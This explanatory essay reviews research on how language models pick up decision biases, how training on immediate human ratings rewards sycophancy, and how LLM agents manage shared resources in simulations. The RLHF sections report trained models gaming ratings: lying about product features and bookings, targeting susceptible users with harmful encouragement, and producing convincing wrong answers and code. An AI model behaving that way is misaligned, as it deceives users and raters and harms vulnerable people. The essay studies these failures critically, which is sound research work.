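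404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives some of the figures side by side. In one of its examples, a person who hates a job that helps many others faces the same decision whether they ask "Do I quit?" or "Do I stay?"

| Measure | People | The four models |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic choice when it means taking action | About half | About half |
| Altruistic choice when it means changing nothing | About half | 99.25% on average |
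| Gap between "yes" and "no" versions of a question | 4.6 points | 9.8 to 33.7 points |

The models' yes-no gap was two to seven times the human one. The first two rows are harder to describe as amplification. People generally have an omission bias, but on these questions they chose the altruistic option about half the time whether or not it meant acting, so the models had no measurable human bias to amplify. Sharpening doesn't explain the result either. If people are evenly split however the question is worded, neither answer is much likelier than the other, so picking the likelier one wouldn't lead a model to choose inaction nearly every time.

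Omission bias comes closest to shortsightedness of all the biases in these studies. A model that favours inaction would recommend that a town leave its old water pipes alone, but also that a town with a good maintenance budget keep it. The bias harms the future when protecting it requires a change, and helps when existing arrangements already protect it. The models' altruistic answers to the drought question also count against a general bias toward the present, since saving water means giving something up now for a shared benefit later.

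### How much of the bias belongs to the question

In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) points out that an answer of "no" rejects a proposal, is a particular word, and is usually the option printed last. A model could favor "no" for any of these reasons. Huang varied them separately across 20 moral dilemmas and ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, in 1.35 million trials. On Huang's scale, 0 means no bias and 1 or −1 means the strongest possible bias.

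With extended reasoning off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest apparent bias, at −0.91, but −0.70 of this came from a pull toward the word "no" and −0.21 from a pull toward the last option. Huang found no clear sign that the model favored rejecting proposals as such. GPT-5.6-Luna, a small model, seemed almost unbiased with reasoning off, at −0.08, but after balancing the words, labels and positions, Huang found a pull of +0.42 toward approving whatever the question proposed. The usual check, which asks the question both ways round, would have flagged Claude Sonnet 4.5 and missed GPT-5.6-Luna's bias toward approval.

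Huang also had the models state their decisions in free text, without listed options, and used another model to classify the answers. These decisions agreed well with ratings that Huang had collected separately on graded scales. The models therefore seem to have fairly steady moral views, and much of the apparent yes-no bias comes from the question format. The format still matters for people who ask an assistant yes-or-no questions.

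If models had learned their yes-no bias from people, they would probably lean toward agreeing, because people answering surveys tend to agree with whatever the question proposes (acquiescence bias). *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models that were already a generation old and found that they leaned toward "no", whether that meant agreeing or disagreeing. In English, replacing the neutral labels A and B with yes and no raised the number of answers on the "no" side by 31% to 203%, depending on the model.

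### Where in training a bias arises

Models can learn a bias directly from text. In *Generative Language Models Exhibit Social Identity Biases* (2023), researchers further trained models on Twitter posts by American partisans, and the models took on the biases in those posts. It is harder to tell which stage of ordinary training has the most effect on a model's biases.

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tried to separate the effects of the two training stages. They trained two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two sets of instruction data, which are collections of requests paired with good answers. They ran each combination three times with different random starting conditions, to tell real differences from chance, and measured 32 biases in every resulting model. They tested for anchoring, the influence of an irrelevant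 number, with two prompts. The neutral prompt asked what share of a budget to allocate, and the biased prompt first asked whether the share should be more than 74%. The bias score was the difference between the two answers, rescaled to lie between −1 and 1.

Itzhak and colleagues found that models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data. They measured this with a silhouette score, which is near 1 when groups are clearly separate and near 0 when they overlap. Grouping models by pretraining scored 0.104, grouping by instruction data scored 0.028, and random grouping scored 0.014. They found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral trained by other developers.

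Pretraining mattered more, but a score of 0.104 means the groups still overlapped heavily. The two original models also differ in architecture and size, so their pretraining text alone may not explain the difference. In the researchers' own runs, the later training used only example answers, not the human ratings that commercial developers also use.

Cheung and colleagues appear to contradict this result. In their fourth study, they compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The version that developers had adapted for use as a chatbot had strong omission and yes-no biases, according to *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025). The pretrained version had neither bias, and neither did Centaur, which researchers had trained further on data from psychology experiments. Cheung and colleagues concluded that the biases probably come from adapting models to be chatbots.

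The two findings are not hard to reconcile, because Itzhak and colleagues also saw little bias in the pretrained models. On a test of the tendency to accept an argument because one likes its conclusion, T5 scored −0.03 before its original instruction training and 0.50 after it. OLMo went from 0.04 to −0.32. When the researchers swapped the instruction data, most versions of T5 still scored positive and most versions of OLMo negative. They infer that pretraining leaves a hidden tendency and that later training brings it out. The early scores may instead be low because a model that only continues text answers questions too erratically for any bias to show.

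Centaur is the more surprising case for the idea that models inherit human biases, because its extra training used choices people made in experiments, yet it didn't exaggerate their biases. The exaggeration appeared in the chatbot, which its developers had trained toward answers they and their users considered good. Maximilian Maier, one of the researchers, told Dolan that asking people how much they like a model's responses isn't enough to detect such biases, and that developers should test for inconsistency as cognitive psychologists do. A rater who judges an answer on its own can't tell that the model would have advised the opposite if the question had been reworded.

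At least one bias may not need this later stage. *Relative Value Encoding in Large Language Models* reports preliminary evidence that models without fine-tuning or human feedback tend to prefer an option that did well against its past alternatives over one with a higher payoff. Someone with this bias might choose the best bakery in a poor town over the second-best bakery in a rich one, even though the second-best bakery sells better bread. In earlier research, telling models to estimate the expected payoffs before choosing almost eliminated the bias.

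### Training for good conduct and caution about risk

Testing Bini and colleagues' guess about human feedback requires comparing models before and after training. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, made this comparison for risk preferences. They first measured them in 50 models with five methods, asking each question 100 times. In one test, the model had $10 and could invest any part of it, with a 67% chance of losing the amount invested and a 33% chance of winning two and a half times that amount. Each dollar invested gains about 15 cents on average (0.33 × 2.5 − 0.67), so a model maximizing its average return would invest all $10. Some models did, and others invested nothing.

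Models with better safety or ethics ratings tended to be more cautious. To see whether one caused the other, Ouyang and colleagues further trained several models, including GPT-4o and versions of Llama and Qwen, on data that promoted harmless, helpful and honest behaviour. A 10% rise in a model's ethics score lowered its appetite for risk by 2% to 8%. Some of the retrained models refused to invest at all, and telling them to be more adventurous didn't undo the change.

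They then had models forecast companies' investment from transcripts of calls in which executives discuss their results. Light or moderate training of this kind sometimes improved the forecasts, but heavier training made the models underestimate how much the companies planned to invest.

This is good evidence that training for one quality can unintentionally change another. It isn't evidence of impatience, because every test of risk was a single decision with no delay, and Ouyang and colleagues don't treat caution as a mistake. Caution can favour the long term or work against it. A risk-averse adviser might replace old pipes to avoid a flood, and also reject a research project that would probably pay off in ten years but might fail.

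### Copying a bias from its description

In Bini and colleagues' tests, models became less rational when they were told about human errors and warned to avoid them. *Mimicry Without Understanding* (Yechiam and Tarabeih, 2026) looked more closely at how this happens. Yechiam and Tarabeih told GPT-4o and a Qwen model that two invented currencies, Tenits and Tanas, were worth exactly the same but that people preferred, for instance, 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas. The models then chose between a sure payment in one currency and a lottery that paid 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas with equal chances.

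The models picked the sure payment more often when it was in Tenits, the currency that people liked. This preference weakened as following it meant giving up more money, most clearly when the sure payment was only 5, half of what the lottery paid. So the models were weighing the cost as well as copying people's preference. Copying may be reasonable here, since people might have some good reason to like Tenits.

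That justification did not apply in the second experiment, where the models learned that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. Anyone would if the two currencies were worth the same, so the choice contains no information about which currency people like, but it still led the models to favour Tenits.

Yechiam and Tarabeih also gave the models scientific papers on loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. Its strength is measured by a number, λ. Someone with a λ of 1.96 feels a $5 loss as strongly as a $9.80 gain, so they refuse a coin toss that wins $6 or loses $5. Someone with a λ of 1.07 feels the same loss as strongly as a $5.35 gain and accepts. The models read one of three reviews, which estimated human λ at 1.96, 1.31 and 1.07, and then decided whether to accept a series of such bets. Their own choices showed stronger loss aversion when the review reported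 a higher λ, even though the papers describe loss aversion as a bias.

This result may be partly due to the prompt, which told the models to answer using only the information provided. A model that had just read about loss-averse people had little else to go on. A paper seen once during pretraining might also have much less influence than one in the prompt. Still, the experiment gives some support to the idea that models reverse their preferences on the textbook question about $100 today because they have read about people doing so. A direct test would replace the loss aversion papers with papers on hyperbolic discounting and check whether the model's discount rate followed the published ones.

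### Stereotypes about people who don't exist

In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used invented groups to look for biases that models form themselves, since the models' training text could not contain stereotypes about those groups. They adapted a method from psychology, where Bai, Fiske and Griffiths (2022) had argued in *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result From Locally Adaptive Exploration* that people can come to believe that identical groups differ simply by not exploring enough.

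*The AI That Learns to Stereotype, and the Lawsuits Catching Up*, an article from the design company ZURB, describes a game in which a model advises a fictional mayor on hiring for 20 jobs from four made-up ethnic groups. Every candidate is equally likely to succeed, but the model isn't told this and gets only the results of its own choices. After one member of a group called the Aimas failed as a doctor, the model stopped hiring Aimas as doctors and steered them toward work as janitors.

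A simple recruiter would do the same. Suppose every candidate has an 80% chance of succeeding, and the recruiter tries one person from each group in each of the 20 jobs. For each job, the recruiter then hires only from groups whose first candidate succeeded. Each group's first candidate will fail in about four jobs. The recruiter will never hire from that group for those jobs again, so will never learn that the failures were bad luck.

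ZURB scores segregation on a scale where 2 means the groups are completely sorted into different jobs. People scored 0.84 and OpenAI's o3 scored 1.83. On average, the models stereotyped about 65% more than people did. Wu and colleagues report that newer and larger models produced more unequal allocations.

The belief about Aimas is new, so the experiment rules out the simplest form of inheritance, in which a model repeats a particular prejudice from its training data. Models may still have learned from human text to generalize quickly from a few cases, since people in the same game also sorted the groups, though less than the models did. Another possible explanation is that any system that learns from its own choices and prefers what has worked so far would behave this way, even if it had never been trained on human text. The experiment can't show which explanation is right.

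The hiring game is closer than the moral dilemmas to shortsightedness in the strict sense. Giving an Aima doctor a second chance means accepting worse expected results now, since the evidence so far is unfavourable, in return for information that would improve later hiring. A recruiter who cares little about later hires won't do it. But because the groups are in fact equal, the recruiter's candidates still succeed four times in five, so the score reflects neither the mistake nor the harm to the Aimas.

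In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) found that many model agents interacting without central direction settled on shared conventions. Strong collective biases could also arise in the process even when the agents had none individually, so testing one model at a time would miss them.

### Whether newer models are worse

Marin-Llobet and colleagues use findings like these to argue that cleaner training data would not solve the problem. Their strongest example is work on dialect by Valentin Hofmann and colleagues, in which several widely used models described African Americans positively when asked directly. But when the models read the same content in African American English and in standard American English, they were more likely to give speakers of African American English lower-status jobs, convict them of crimes and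 sentence them to death. In their interpretation, training on human preferences teaches a model to give the unbiased answer without removing the association that guides its decisions. The hidden bias grows as models get larger.

This could explain why a model passes an obvious test and fails a disguised one. The hiring game supports the claim about newer models, but tests of other biases don't show the same trend. More advanced models did better on Bini and colleagues' questions about beliefs and on the deadline test. Huang found that neither release date nor size predicted which models had the largest biases. Claude Opus 5 had several moderate biases with its reasoning switched off and only small ones at its highest reasoning setting.

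Differences between the tasks could account for the split. When a model is asked for a probability, or whether a payment will arrive in time, it can work out the right answer, and better reasoning helps. In the hiring game the facts are hidden, and a model that is quick to find patterns in a few cases will find patterns that aren't there. Ryan Liu, one of Wu's co-authors, blames the training that makes models good at generalizing from a few examples, an ability that helps them in mathematics and programming. Decisions about the distant future involve both kinds of task. Working out what a loan will cost in ten years is arithmetic, and newer models should do it better. Judging from three early successes and a failure whether a new technology will pay off by then is more like the hiring game.

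Marin-Llobet and colleagues also contrast the growth of bias in models with its decline in people over the centuries. This compares a few years of software releases with hundreds of years of history, without a common measure. Their call for a public register of results from tests repeated on every new model is more convincing, since without one nobody can say which biases are growing. Lehr discloses that he owns equity in a company that works on removing bias from machine learning, though the company doesn't build language models and didn't fund the essay.

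### People who adopt a model's bias

A biased AI system does more damage if people follow its advice. In hiring experiments by Kyra Wilson and colleagues, which Marin-Llobet and colleagues describe, participants chose candidates with help from an AI system that favoured one racial group. When the bias was moderate, the participants' choices matched the system's preferences almost exactly, whichever group it favoured. They resisted its preferences only when the bias was extreme and obvious.

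Marin-Llobet and colleagues see this as part of a loop in which a model's bias changes people's decisions, those decisions end up in the text and ratings that train the next model, and the bias compounds. They cite an experiment only for the first step. The partisan Twitter study makes the second step plausible because the models in it absorbed the biases of new text, but it didn't involve people influenced by a model.

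The loop makes people more biased only if the model exaggerates their bias and they follow its advice. Suppose managers favour one of two equally qualified groups in 55% of cases. A model trained on their decisions and run at a temperature of 0.5 will favour that group in 60% of cases. If the managers then move halfway toward the model's advice, they favour the group in 57% of cases, and the next model learns from those decisions. After four rounds, the managers favour the group in 73% of cases. They would have stayed at 55% if the model had copied them exactly or if they had ignored its advice.

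The managers' resistance to extreme bias would eventually slow the loop, as would outside evidence such as the later performance of the people they hired. Both checks are weaker for advice about the future. A recommendation to postpone one repair for a year rarely looks extreme, even if the system gives it to every town that asks, and evidence that it was wrong may arrive only after several generations of models have been released. Whether people would follow such advice as readily as the managers did is unknown, since the hiring experiments did not involve delay. Cheung and colleagues tested only what models advise, and Maier told Dolan that how far such advice sways people in practice is still an open question.

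## Training on immediate human approval

People who rate a model's answers usually do so within minutes, before anyone has acted on the advice. Developers then train the model to earn higher ratings, so it could learn to give advice that sounds good but turns out badly, even if every rater cared about the future.

### From comparisons to scores

A rater typically reads two answers to the same prompt, A and B, and picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train the network that predicts ratings, called a reward model, which gives each answer a score, r. They commonly assume that raters choose according to a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

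P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

Two answers with equal scores are each preferred half the time, and an answer that scores 1.1 higher than its rival is preferred about 75% of the time. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. If 60 raters in 100 prefer answer A to answer B, the best fit puts A's score about 0.41 above B's. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding 5 to every score would not change the predicted preferences.

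Developers then train the language model toward answers with high scores, usually with a penalty for drifting far from its original behaviour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the ideal result of this training, in which the new probability of each answer is proportional to

(original probability) × exp(βr)

where β is the strength of the training. If a user says something false, the model can either agree or correct them. When a share p of raters prefers the agreeing answer, the formula multiplies the odds of agreement by (p/(1 − p))^β. The table shows how often the model agrees with the false statement after training.

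| Training strength (β) | 60% of raters prefer agreement; model agreed 30% of the time | 40% of raters prefer agreement; model agreed 30% of the time | 60% of raters prefer agreement; model agreed 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 30% | 30% | 1% |
| 1 | 39% | 22% | 1.5% |
| 5 | 76% | 5% | 7% |
| 10 | 96% | 1% | 37% |

If raters mildly prefer responses that agree with the user, strong training makes the model agree almost every time. This is amplification in the strict sense, because the model's tendency is stronger than that of the people who trained it. If most raters instead prefer responses that correct the user, the same training nearly eliminates sycophancy. A model already confident of the facts changes little unless the training is very strong.

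Correction can score higher on average even when most raters usually prefer agreement, because lopsided choices count for more. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the agreeing answer in nine comparisons out of ten, and 99% prefer the correction in the tenth, where agreeing would be dangerous. If the score gap in each comparison is the log-odds of the raters' preference, the average gap is (9 × 0.41 − 4.6)/10, or about −0.09, so the reward model scores correction slightly higher.

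### Why raters reward agreement

Shapira and colleagues tested whether public reward models favor answers that agree with a user's mistake. They took factual questions, added a mistaken belief to each, and had a model write 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. On 30% to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. They then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers made the result more sycophantic on the prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher, and less sycophantic on the others.

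Shapira and colleagues' experiment is better evidence about causes than most earlier work, which compared models before and after training without isolating what had changed. For example, *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) names human feedback training as the cause of models' habit of backing down when challenged because that explanation fits the data, but it doesn't examine the models' internals. However, Shapira and colleagues started from finished reward models, so their experiment can't show whether the tilt came from the raters or from errors in fitting the scores.

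Other evidence suggests that raters contribute to sycophancy. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reports that Sharma and colleagues analysed preference data that Anthropic had collected and found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* (2026) reports that the same study found sycophancy in all five assistants it tested.

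Raters might reward agreement because it seems kind, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, since that person holds the belief expressed in the prompt. A developer could test this by having different people write the prompts and rate the answers.

People also like agreement about their own conduct. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested 11 models on requests for personal advice and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. On 2,000 Reddit posts where forum members had voted that the writer was in the wrong, the models took the writer's side in 51% of cases.

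In one experiment by Cheng and colleagues, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with an AI model. Some used a model that endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models do, and others used one that did so less often. People who talked to the more flattering model judged themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. An expanded version of the study, published in *Science* in March 2026, included three experiments with 2,405 participants and reached the same conclusion.

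The participants stated their intentions immediately after the conversation, so the experiment doesn't show what happened to their relationships. Its interpretation also depends on repair being desirable, which is a reasonable guess when the participant was in the wrong. An apology is difficult at the time and its benefits come later, so advice that discourages it resembles the shortsightedness that critics worry about. If developers train on ratings that favor such advice, the model learns to give more of it.

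### What a rating leaves out

In the Bradley–Terry formula, an answer's score depends only on the prompt and the answer, so nothing that happens after the rating can affect it. A rater who wants to reward good consequences has to predict them, and Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *RLHS* that the answer itself influences the prediction.

Suppose a customer wants a television with 8K resolution. A television with 8K is worth 10 to them, and one without it is worth −10 after the cost of returning it. The shop stocks no 8K televisions. An honest assistant says so, and the customer leaves with nothing, which is worth 0. A dishonest one says that one of the models has 8K, and the customer expects to gain 10. A rater who believes both assistants will prefer the dishonest one by 10 to 0, although its advice is worth −10. An assistant can therefore raise its rating either by giving better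 advice or by making people too optimistic.

This applies to current evaluations as well as to training. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), researchers offered 5,960 American adults a chatbot that helps people prepare for a doctor's appointment. Users reported immediately afterwards how prepared and satisfied they felt, and independent clinicians judged the chatbot's advice for safety and completeness, but neither set of ratings measured whether the appointments went better.

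### Ratings before and after the consequences

Liang and colleagues tested whether the timing of the rating matters. They trained two small models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, to advise customers in a shop, diners choosing a restaurant and students choosing a course. In each scenario, the assistant could see the price and eight features of three options, and the user had to ask about them. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the users, simulated what happened to them and compared pairs of conversations. The researchers collected 11,000 comparisons for each task.

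One version of each assistant learned from comparisons made at the end of the conversation, and another from comparisons made after the simulated user had acted and found out, for example, whether the television met their needs. Liang and colleagues call the second method hindsight simulation.

They also scored how well the users did. A user who bought nothing scored 0, and one whose purchase lacked the required feature scored −1. A successful purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so someone who spent $1,000 when an $800 television would have met the need scored 0.8.

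When the shop assistant was trained on immediate ratings, its satisfaction scores rose throughout, but its users' results fell below zero. It learned to claim that televisions had features they lacked. The assistant trained with hindsight improved on both measures.

Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B with 200 people, who shopped in ten of the scenarios. The participants rated the assistant after deciding what to buy and again after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

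| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual result for the user (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

People could not tell the good adviser from the bad one before they learned the outcome. This answers the worry that a language model playing a customer in training might be more gullible than a real one. The two assistants' training differed only in what the rater knew, so the experiment shows that the missing information caused the difference between them.

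The consequences in this experiment are very simple. Participants were told the outcome and didn't have to live with an unsuitable television. The hidden fact already existed when they asked about it, so a rater with the product sheet could have caught the lie immediately. Raters have no such reference for advice about a career or a town's water pipes. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that complex situations with many stages would need more elaborate simulations.

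### Learning which users to manipulate

User ratings appeal to developers because they are free and plentiful. In an early experiment, described in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a version of Llama-3-8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down signals from simulated users. The model had already been through safety training, and almost all of its behavior was acceptable at the start.

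Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. When users of a therapy chatbot wanted encouragement to take drugs or commit violence, the model learned to give it. On political questions, it agreed with extreme opinions. When a booking tool failed, the model learned to tell users that the booking had succeeded, since they couldn't see the error and rated the conversation before the date of travel. Their ratings reflected missing information rather than impatience, and would have been very different once they tried to travel.

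The researchers then changed the setup so that only a small minority of the therapy chatbot's users rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when these susceptible users were 2% of the total, the model learned to recognise them from hints about their character and encouraged only them. Suppose susceptible users give +1 for encouragement and −1 for honest advice, and everyone else does the reverse. Honest advice for everyone earns an average of 0.96, and encouragement for everyone earns −0.96. A model that can tell the two groups apart earns 1. The gain of 0.04 is small, but training keeps favouring it because harming the minority doesn't reduce the reward from the majority.

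Two remedies worked poorly. Mixing in standard safety data, even as 75% of the training material, did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy setting but improved the models' scores on safety tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations before training helped more, but in the booking task the trained model stopped lying and talked users out of the trip instead. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often failed to detect the change, as can be expected when a model misbehaves with only one user in fifty.

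This study shows what training will do if some users reward harmful advice, but not how many real people would, because every user in it was a language model following the researchers' instructions. In the setting where users asked whether to try something dangerous, those who tried it were programmed to have a good time and rate the conversation highly, which the researchers admit is unrealistic. Feedback from real users has had a similar effect at least once. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it flattered people excessively.

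### A disputed result about wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models to answer questions about long stories and to write computer programs. They paid 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge whether the answers and programs were correct. The evaluators had three minutes for each story question and ten for each program.

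Training raised people's approval of the answers by 6 to 14 percentage points but hardly improved accuracy. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 30% to 48% for programs. For story questions, it rose from 41% to 65% with one reward model and from 47% to 70% with another. The models had learned to invent statistics and to write tangled code that passed the simple tests people tried. Models trained on whether the answer was correct misled people much less often.

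In December 2025, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll published a critique titled *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the original study's software had cut each story to about a tenth of its length, so the model lacked the information to answer more than 85% of the questions. The reward model received none of the story, so it could score an argument only on how convincing it sounded. The software also cut short about 30% of the programming problems.

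Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the two story experiments with a newer model, full stories and several smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they cut the stories short again and hid them from the reward model, but kept their other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy didn't fall as its reward rose. So they can't attribute the original result to the shortened stories alone.

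Wen and colleagues defended their design in a reply published with the LessWrong version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They argued that training software commonly shortens text and that real raters with little time can't check a long article either. This is true of some raters, but the original paper presented its setup as standard practice and didn't mention the missing stories.

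The critique makes the study weak evidence that ordinary training on paid raters' judgments teaches models to mislead. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human evaluation, the other story experiment or the programming experiment, so those original findings are in doubt but not refuted. They also accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. Their corrected experiment is consistent with Liang and colleagues' result in one important way. Training improved the answers when the rater could see whether they were right, but otherwise the model could learn only from how convincing they were.

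### Is approval-seeking shortsighted?

A model that seeks approval may have no attitude to the future. Its training contains no discount rate, and it may be patient when offered a choice between a smaller payment now and a larger one later. Sycophancy often has nothing to do with time, since a model that agrees that Nice is the capital of France is wrong as soon as it answers. On this view, calling such a model shortsighted confuses seeking approval with undervaluing the future.

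The objection is right about the model. Liang and colleagues' two assistants began as copies of the same network, so they started with the same preferences about time, whatever those were. As with the company scored only on its first year, the fault was in what the score covered. A questionnaire about money would probably not detect that fault.

But the advice can still be short-termist if the person would not endorse it on reflection. In the shopping study, participants' average rating of the first assistant fell by more than a point once they knew what its advice had led to.

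The objection also weakens the claim that the model inherited human impatience. The raters in these experiments didn't know the consequences, so they didn't undervalue them. A model can absorb their liking for agreement and their trust in confident claims. To test whether it also absorbs impatience, researchers could show patient and impatient raters the same consequences, train a separate model on each group's choices, and compare the models' advice. None of the experiments described here did this.

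### Would better raters solve the problem?

If missing information causes the trouble, supplying it should help, and most of the evidence suggests it does. Models misled people less when Wen and colleagues trained them on correct answers, and Liang and colleagues' assistant became useful when its raters learned the outcome. According to Shapira and colleagues' analysis, sycophancy grows only when sycophantic answers score higher, and subtracting a suitable penalty for agreeing with false statements would stop the growth. Applying the penalty requires detecting agreement reliably, which is difficult when a model agrees by leaving things out.

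*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) takes the opposite view, that no amount of preference data can remove sycophancy. A choice between two answers compresses a person's many-part judgment into one bit, which loses the information that distinguishes a better answer from a more agreeable one. This is a good argument against collecting more ratings of the same kind. It is less convincing against using better-informed raters, whose choices would contain different information, and it conflicts with the finding that most prompts in Shapira and colleagues' test already favoured correction.

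Some kinds of advice can be evaluated over longer periods. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) measured people's distress a week and a month after a single session with a chatbot. The chatbot's advantage over the control group was still detectable after a month but smaller than after a week, which an immediate rating could not have shown. But such studies take a lot of work. In the seven-week nutrition trial in *When LLMs Can't Help* (2025), participants logged their meals daily and answered a weekly questionnaire, while the researchers dealt with a lost data connection and had to retrain one of their models. Training can also require many evaluations. Liang and colleagues needed 11,000 comparisons for each simple task.

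Waiting longer also gives a model more opportunity to influence the person who will rate it. Williams and colleagues expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for training over long periods improve. They found no significant increase in harm when they trained on conversations of up to ten steps, but they attribute this to unstable training.

Raters can't wait eight years to see how advice about water pipes turns out, so their ratings have to depend on a forecast, made by either the rater or a model. Liang and colleagues prove that basing ratings on a simulated outcome removes the incentive to mislead the rater, even when the model produces the simulation itself, as long as the simulation doesn't depend on what the assistant told the user. The simulation can still be wrong. If it made the forecasting mistake that Bini and colleagues found in large models, training would reward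 the assistant for advice based on that mistake.

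## Model agents in simulated commons and markets

When a model trains on ratings, it deals with one person at a time. But institutions often fail because several parties share a resource or compete for the same customers, and each makes sensible choices that leave them all worse off. Researchers have put language models into simplified versions of these situations as agents, which make a series of decisions and see the result of each before making the next.

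If the agents fail as institutions do, there are at least three possible reasons. They may have learned to fail this way from human data, they may be following an instruction to win, or the game may lead any player to fail. To tell which reason applies, an experiment has to change one of these factors while holding the others fixed.

| Possible source of the failure | Control condition | Result that would point to this source |
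|---|---|---|
| Human data | A program that has never seen human text plays the same game | The program avoids the failure |
| The instruction | The same model plays with different wording | The failure changes with the wording |
| The game | People play it, or the rules become more forgiving | People fail too, and the failure goes away when the rules change |

### Five agents and a lake

In *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), Piatti, Jin and colleagues introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five copies of a model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents decide privately how much to catch, then see everyone's catch and talk about it. The remaining fish double by the next month, up to the lake's capacity. If fewer than 5 tons are left, the fishery collapses permanently. Two other versions use the same arithmetic, one with shepherds sharing a pasture and the other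 with factory owners polluting a river.

Five agents can each catch 10 tons of fish every month, because the 50 tons left in the lake grow back to 100. If each takes 12 tons instead, the lake holds 80 tons in the second month and 40 in the third, when the agents try to take 60 and empty it. Each agent ends up with 32 tons, compared with 120 from a year of catching 10 a month. Even a selfish agent does better by holding back, as long as the others do too.

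Piatti and colleagues ran each model 15 times, for up to 12 months.

| Model | Runs in which the resource lasted 12 months |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 46.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40.0% |
| Qwen-110B | 20.0% |
| GPT-4 | 6.7% |
| Eight others, including Llama 3 70B and Claude 3 Sonnet | 0% |

Most of the models that always failed used up the whole resource in the first month. When Piatti and colleagues stopped agents based on the four most successful models from communicating, the agents overused the resource by about 22% more. When they could communicate, the agents agreed on sustainable limits in most conversations.

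These failures look more like poor planning than indifference to the future. When Piatti and colleagues told the agents how much everyone could take before the resource would shrink, it lasted four months longer on average. An agent that understood the consequences but didn't care about them would have had no reason to change. However, the agents may simply have adopted the stated amount as their limit. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) describes a similar result by Nguyen and colleagues, whose agents managed a resource better when they explicitly considered future consequences.

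GovSim had no human players, so it couldn't show whether people would have done better. *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues, 2025) put groups of people and groups of GPT-4 agents in the same simulated orchard. Apples grow back faster when more are left on a tree, and a tree disappears when somebody picks its last apple. To make things harder, the researchers added a program that picked apples constantly and removed others at random.

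With or without communication, people left more apples and trees than the models did. Communication made little difference to people but helped the models a lot. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues suggest that people refrained from taking the last apple, while the models tended to take it. Since people could sustain the orchard, players can avoid depleting it, and the models were not copying what these people did. But the people saw the orchard on a screen, while GPT-4 received a written description, and some of the gap may come from information missing from the description.

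### Scarcity and newer models

Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, tested eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, in the GovSim fishery. Each of the five agents needed seven fish a round and dropped out permanently if it couldn't cover a shortfall from its savings. Rehm compared three versions of the lake. In the first, it could yield 50 fish a round, and the agents together needed 35. In the second, early abundance just made up for a later decline. In the third, the yield fell to 28, so the agents could not all survive on fishing alone.

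Some groups could also write laws, as short computer programs, and vote on them.

| Version of the lake | Everyone avoided starvation for 12 rounds, no laws | With laws |
|---|---|---|
| Plentiful | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Tight | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Too small for five | 0% | 2.5% |

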